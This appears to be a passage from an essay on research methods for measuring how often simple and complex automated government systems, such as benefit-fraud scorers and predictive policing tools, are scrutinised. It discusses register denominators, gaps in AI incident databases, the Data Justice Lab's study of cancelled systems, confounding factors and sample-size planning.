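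But if the researcher takes the number of systems in use from a register that lists every complex system and only 200 of the simple ones, both rates appear to be 10% and the difference vanishes. With only 100 simple systems on the register, simple systems would appear to get twice as much scrutiny as complex ones. In general:

apparent rate = true rate ÷ share of systems that the register lists

The distortion can be large enough to make a rate impossible to calculate. California's agencies, for example, reported no high-risk systems for the state's first inventory.

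The error occurs because the researcher counts investigations of all systems but divides by the number of registered ones. If registration were unrelated to scrutiny, counting only investigations of registered systems would fix this. About 4 of the 200 registered systems would have been investigated, which gives the correct 2%. But an agency may register a system because a journalist or auditor has just asked about it.

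The researcher also has to decide what counts as one system. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) describes the same difficulty for rates of harm. Regulators can divide driverless-car crashes by miles driven, but in hiring nobody knows how many decisions software influences, even though an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking systems. In a hospital, the denominator could be every output the software produces, every clinician decision made in response to one, or every patient visit during which the software is running.

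The share of systems that have been examined depends on whether "system" means a product or an installation. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model, they examined 100% of the systems if the product counts as one system, but under 1% if each hospital's installation counts separately. If agencies tend to buy complex models from a few vendors and write their own simple rules, counting products will make complex systems look as if they are examined more often than counting installations would.

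### What incident databases leave out

Incident databases, which collect news reports of harm involving AI, look like a convenient source of cases. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that their raw counts mix up how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often that use causes harm. An incident reaches a database only if it passes six filters:

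1. someone can detect the harm;
2. someone recognises it as an AI failure;
3. a record of it survives;
4. the record reaches a person who reports it;
5. the database picks up the report;
6. the incident fits the database's definition.

The second and sixth filters make failures of simple systems less likely to be recorded. Few people would describe a wrong payment caused by a hand-written benefit rule as an AI failure, and a database's editors might not either. If a simple system's failure is half as likely as a complex one's to pass each of these two filters, it is a quarter as likely to appear in the database.

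*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that reports to the AI Incident Database rise when AI gets more public attention, and that individual incidents may get less coverage as systems become routine. Incidents involving an old points table may therefore get little coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that incident databases also over-represent large, English-speaking organisations.

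The number of entries is also a poor guide to the number of failures. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) cautions that a single product can generate many entries. A single entry can also cover many cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Three of the 12 summarised the experiences of many people, so the estimated number of cases rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, while the number of entries rose only sixfold.

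California requires companies to report driverless car crashes, which provides a rare chance to check the AI Incident Database against better records. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* tried to infer from the database alone how the risk was changing, then compared the result with the mandatory reports. Agreement was 0.062 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given this poor result, the database is unlikely to be a good guide to problems with benefit calculators.

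A database entry doesn't show that anyone with the power to correct a system has examined it. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, explain that the database records publicly documented allegations without independently judging every claim. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analysed 962 of its incidents, with 4,743 associated reports, and found only 48 tagged as having a response, such as an acknowledgement from the developer. The tags may miss some responses, but an average of about five reports per incident didn't guarantee one. An official investigation can also fail to correct a system, as when Australia's Ombudsman investigated Robodebt and let it continue.

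### Sixty-one cancelled systems

Cancellation is at least a definite outcome. For *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab, a research group, looked for automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They asked experts for examples and searched news stories, government documents and organisations' websites by keyword. By September 2020 they had found 61 such systems, more than half of them in North America.

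Redden and colleagues don't claim that the list is complete. They compiled it partly to learn what the public could easily find out, so it was bound to miss systems that nobody had noticed. The DUO student-grant score could not have been on the list because it was still running, eight years after it was introduced.

Public bodies stopped 31 of the 61 systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were counted as pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition. Redden and colleagues are unsure how many really were pre-emptive, because some police forces may already have tried the technology. Truly pre-emptive bans don't belong in a scrutiny rate, since there was no system in use to examine.

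Facial recognition also shows that the answer can depend on the unit counted. It accounts for 17 of the 61 cases, or 28%, partly because many American cities passed separate bans. Counted as one technology, it would be one case in 45, or 2%, which would give the attraction claim less support.

The study recorded an average of more than two reasons for each cancellation. These were the most common:

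| Factor | Cases, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |

An agency can discover that a system is ineffective without understanding how it works, so complexity may not have protected systems from that objection, which was the most common. The study's figure of 19 cases of legal action includes nine city council votes for bans. The other ten were legal challenges, eight of which succeeded.

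The effect of media coverage is harder to judge. Critical coverage was a factor in 17 of the 31 cancellations after use, but Redden and colleagues worked mostly from documents and acknowledge that causation is hard to establish. Coverage may have prompted a cancellation, or reporters may have covered a system because it was already in trouble.

Cancellations are also a biased sample of examinations, because the list leaves out systems that passed an audit or failed one but stayed in use. In the invented example, if public bodies cancelled half of the investigated simple systems and all of the investigated complex ones, there would be ten cancellations of each kind. That would hide both the two-to-one ratio of investigations and the fivefold difference in scrutiny rates.

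Cancellation does not always mean that oversight worked. Some British councils dropped a system for scoring the risk of benefit fraud partly because a new national benefit, Universal Credit, had reduced the need for it. New Zealand's police rejected one facial-recognition product in early 2020, and by August they were reportedly setting up another.

### Sorting the case studies by complexity

The study doesn't classify its 61 systems by complexity, but it includes 12 longer case studies on fraud detection, policing and child welfare. One covers two programmes in Los Angeles, so there are 13 systems in all. The fraud and policing cases describe nine of them:

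| System | How it worked | Complexity | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt (Australia) | Averaged yearly income | Simple | Legal challenge |
| MiDAS (Michigan) | Matched records and averaged earnings | Simple | Lawsuit and federal pressure |
| LASER (Los Angeles) | Gave people points, such as five for being on parole | Simple | Campaign and a critical audit |
| PRECOBS (Germany) | Compared new burglaries with patterns that had preceded repeat burglaries | Simple | Independent evaluation found too little benefit |
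| PredPol (Los Angeles) | Predicted crime locations with a model adapted from earthquake aftershocks | More complex | Campaign and audit, though police cited their budget |
| HART (Durham, England) | Combined 509 "votes" based on 34 inputs to predict reoffending | Complex | Dropped in 2020, reason unknown |
| Clearview AI (New Zealand) | Matched faces against more than three billion images | Complex | Police trial found too few matches |
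| SyRI (Netherlands) | Linked government records and flagged addresses for possible fraud | Unclear | Court ruling |
| Risk-based verification (UK) | Scored benefit claims using 40 or 50 variables | Unclear | Councils' own reviews |

The study's overview of the four child-welfare systems describes the objections to them but not how they calculated risk. That makes four simple systems, three more complex ones and six whose complexity is unclear, so between four and ten of the 13 could be simple. Even an exact count would not show how often simple or complex systems are examined, because it would include no systems that survived.

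The gaps aren't random, either. SyRI and risk-based verification are hard to classify because outsiders couldn't find out how they worked. A formula with 50 variables might be a simple sum or a complicated model. A researcher who drops every system whose workings are secret can't learn from the rest how secrecy affects oversight.

The cases are more useful as examples of how deeply people examined each kind of system. Durham's police had officers make their own prediction whenever they used HART, and found that the officers and the model agreed 56% of the time. The German police commissioned an independent evaluation of PRECOBS, a system that people involved described as easy to understand. In Los Angeles, an inspector reviewed two programmes, a points table and a more complex model, but could draw no firm conclusion about either because officers had used them too inconsistently. In these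 few cases, the depth of examination depended more on whether the police had planned an evaluation than on what kind of software they used.

### Differences that could pass for an effect of opacity

Even if a researcher had a complete count of systems and found the invented rates of 2% for simple systems and 10% for complex ones, opacity would not be the only possible explanation, because complex systems might do more important work. Suppose all 100 complex systems and 200 of the simple ones decided who gets benefits or goes to prison, and overseers ignored the other 800 simple ones. Overseers would then have examined 10% of the important systems of each kind.

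The register that lists only 200 simple systems would then happen to give a fair comparison. Whether its omissions matter depends on what the missing systems do.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) describes a way to calculate how strong such a hidden factor would have to be. If one rate is R times the other, a factor linked equally strongly to complexity and to scrutiny could explain the whole gap only if each link were at least:

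R + √(R × (R − 1))

For a fivefold gap, this comes to about 9.5. To explain the gap, high stakes would have to be 9.5 times as common among complex systems and make an examination 9.5 times as likely. If one link were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. This is a demanding standard, but it applies only to hidden factors. It assumes the fivefold gap is correct, so it does not rule out a gap produced by a faulty register.

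Age can distort the comparison in the other direction if the simple systems have had longer to be investigated. If they had been in use for ten years on average and the complex ones for two, overseers would have made 20 investigations in 10,000 system-years for the simple systems and 10 in 200 for the complex ones, a 25-fold difference in the rate.

Someone who knows that a system caused a scandal may be quicker to call it a black box. Stanford's staff called their vaccine rules a "very complex algorithm" after those rules had gone wrong. Examining a system also produces evidence of how complex it is. Outsiders know that Rotterdam's welfare model had 500 decision trees because journalists obtained it. If overseers had investigated ten of 100 complex systems, and a researcher could identify only 50 of the 100, including those ten, the scrutiny rate for complex systems would appear to be 20%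 instead of 10%.

### How to make a fairer comparison

A better study would start with systems in use and only then look for scandals. Since no register is complete, researchers could estimate what it misses with capture-recapture, a method used by ecologists to count animals and epidemiologists to count cases of disease. Suppose the register lists 200 simple systems, a search of purchasing and budget records finds 150, and 30 appear in both. The register includes 30 of the 150, or one in five, so the estimated total is 200 × 5 = 1,000.

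This works only if appearing on one list doesn't make a system more likely to appear on the other. If large, expensive systems tend to be on both, the estimate will be too low. Spreadsheets that officials wrote themselves may be on neither, so researchers would also need to visit a random sample of offices and ask what staff use.

Researchers should then classify each system from its technical documents before searching for audits, lawsuits or news stories. Ideally, two people would do this separately without knowing the system's history. They should record complexity and secrecy as separate variables. Otherwise they won't be able to tell which one affects oversight, which is the problem with comparing the Austrian and Flemish jobseeker models, where the simpler one was also the more open. They should keep systems they can't classify in the study as a separate group.

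The next step is to match a points table that selects benefit claims for investigation with a trained model that does the same job in the same country, for a similar number of people and with similar consequences. The two Dutch benefit agencies that work under the same law come close to such a match, but they are only one pair.

The study would need at least three measures of scrutiny:

- whether anybody outside the team running the system examined it;
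- how long after its launch the examination happened, counting systems that nobody has examined yet as still waiting;
- how deep the examination went, from reading the paperwork, through testing outputs, to comparing decisions with what later happened.

Researchers should record separately whether each examination led to a correction. Otherwise, many impact assessments could count for more than one test that stopped a harmful system.

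A study comparing how often simple and complex systems are examined would need about 140 of each to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 2% and 10%. It would need more than 1,100 of each to have the same chance of detecting a difference between 2% and 4%. The Dutch government's auditors counted 433 AI systems in their 2024 survey, so a study of one country could probably detect only a large difference.

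Smaller studies could follow the same systems over time. Mengesha and colleagues point out that stable biases in reporting tend to cancel out when researchers compare two periods using the same method. For example, if newspapers always cover complex systems more, that wouldn't explain a sudden rise in coverage after an agency published its code. But the comparison wouldn't correct for journalists becoming more interested in AI during the same period.

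None of these designs shows how much scrutiny each kind of system needs. If complex systems have serious faults five times as often as simple ones, overseers who examine them five times as often may just be responding to those faults. An audit office could find out how common faults are in each kind of system, including systems that have never attracted a complaint, by choosing some of its audits by lottery and testing the selected systems equally thoroughly.
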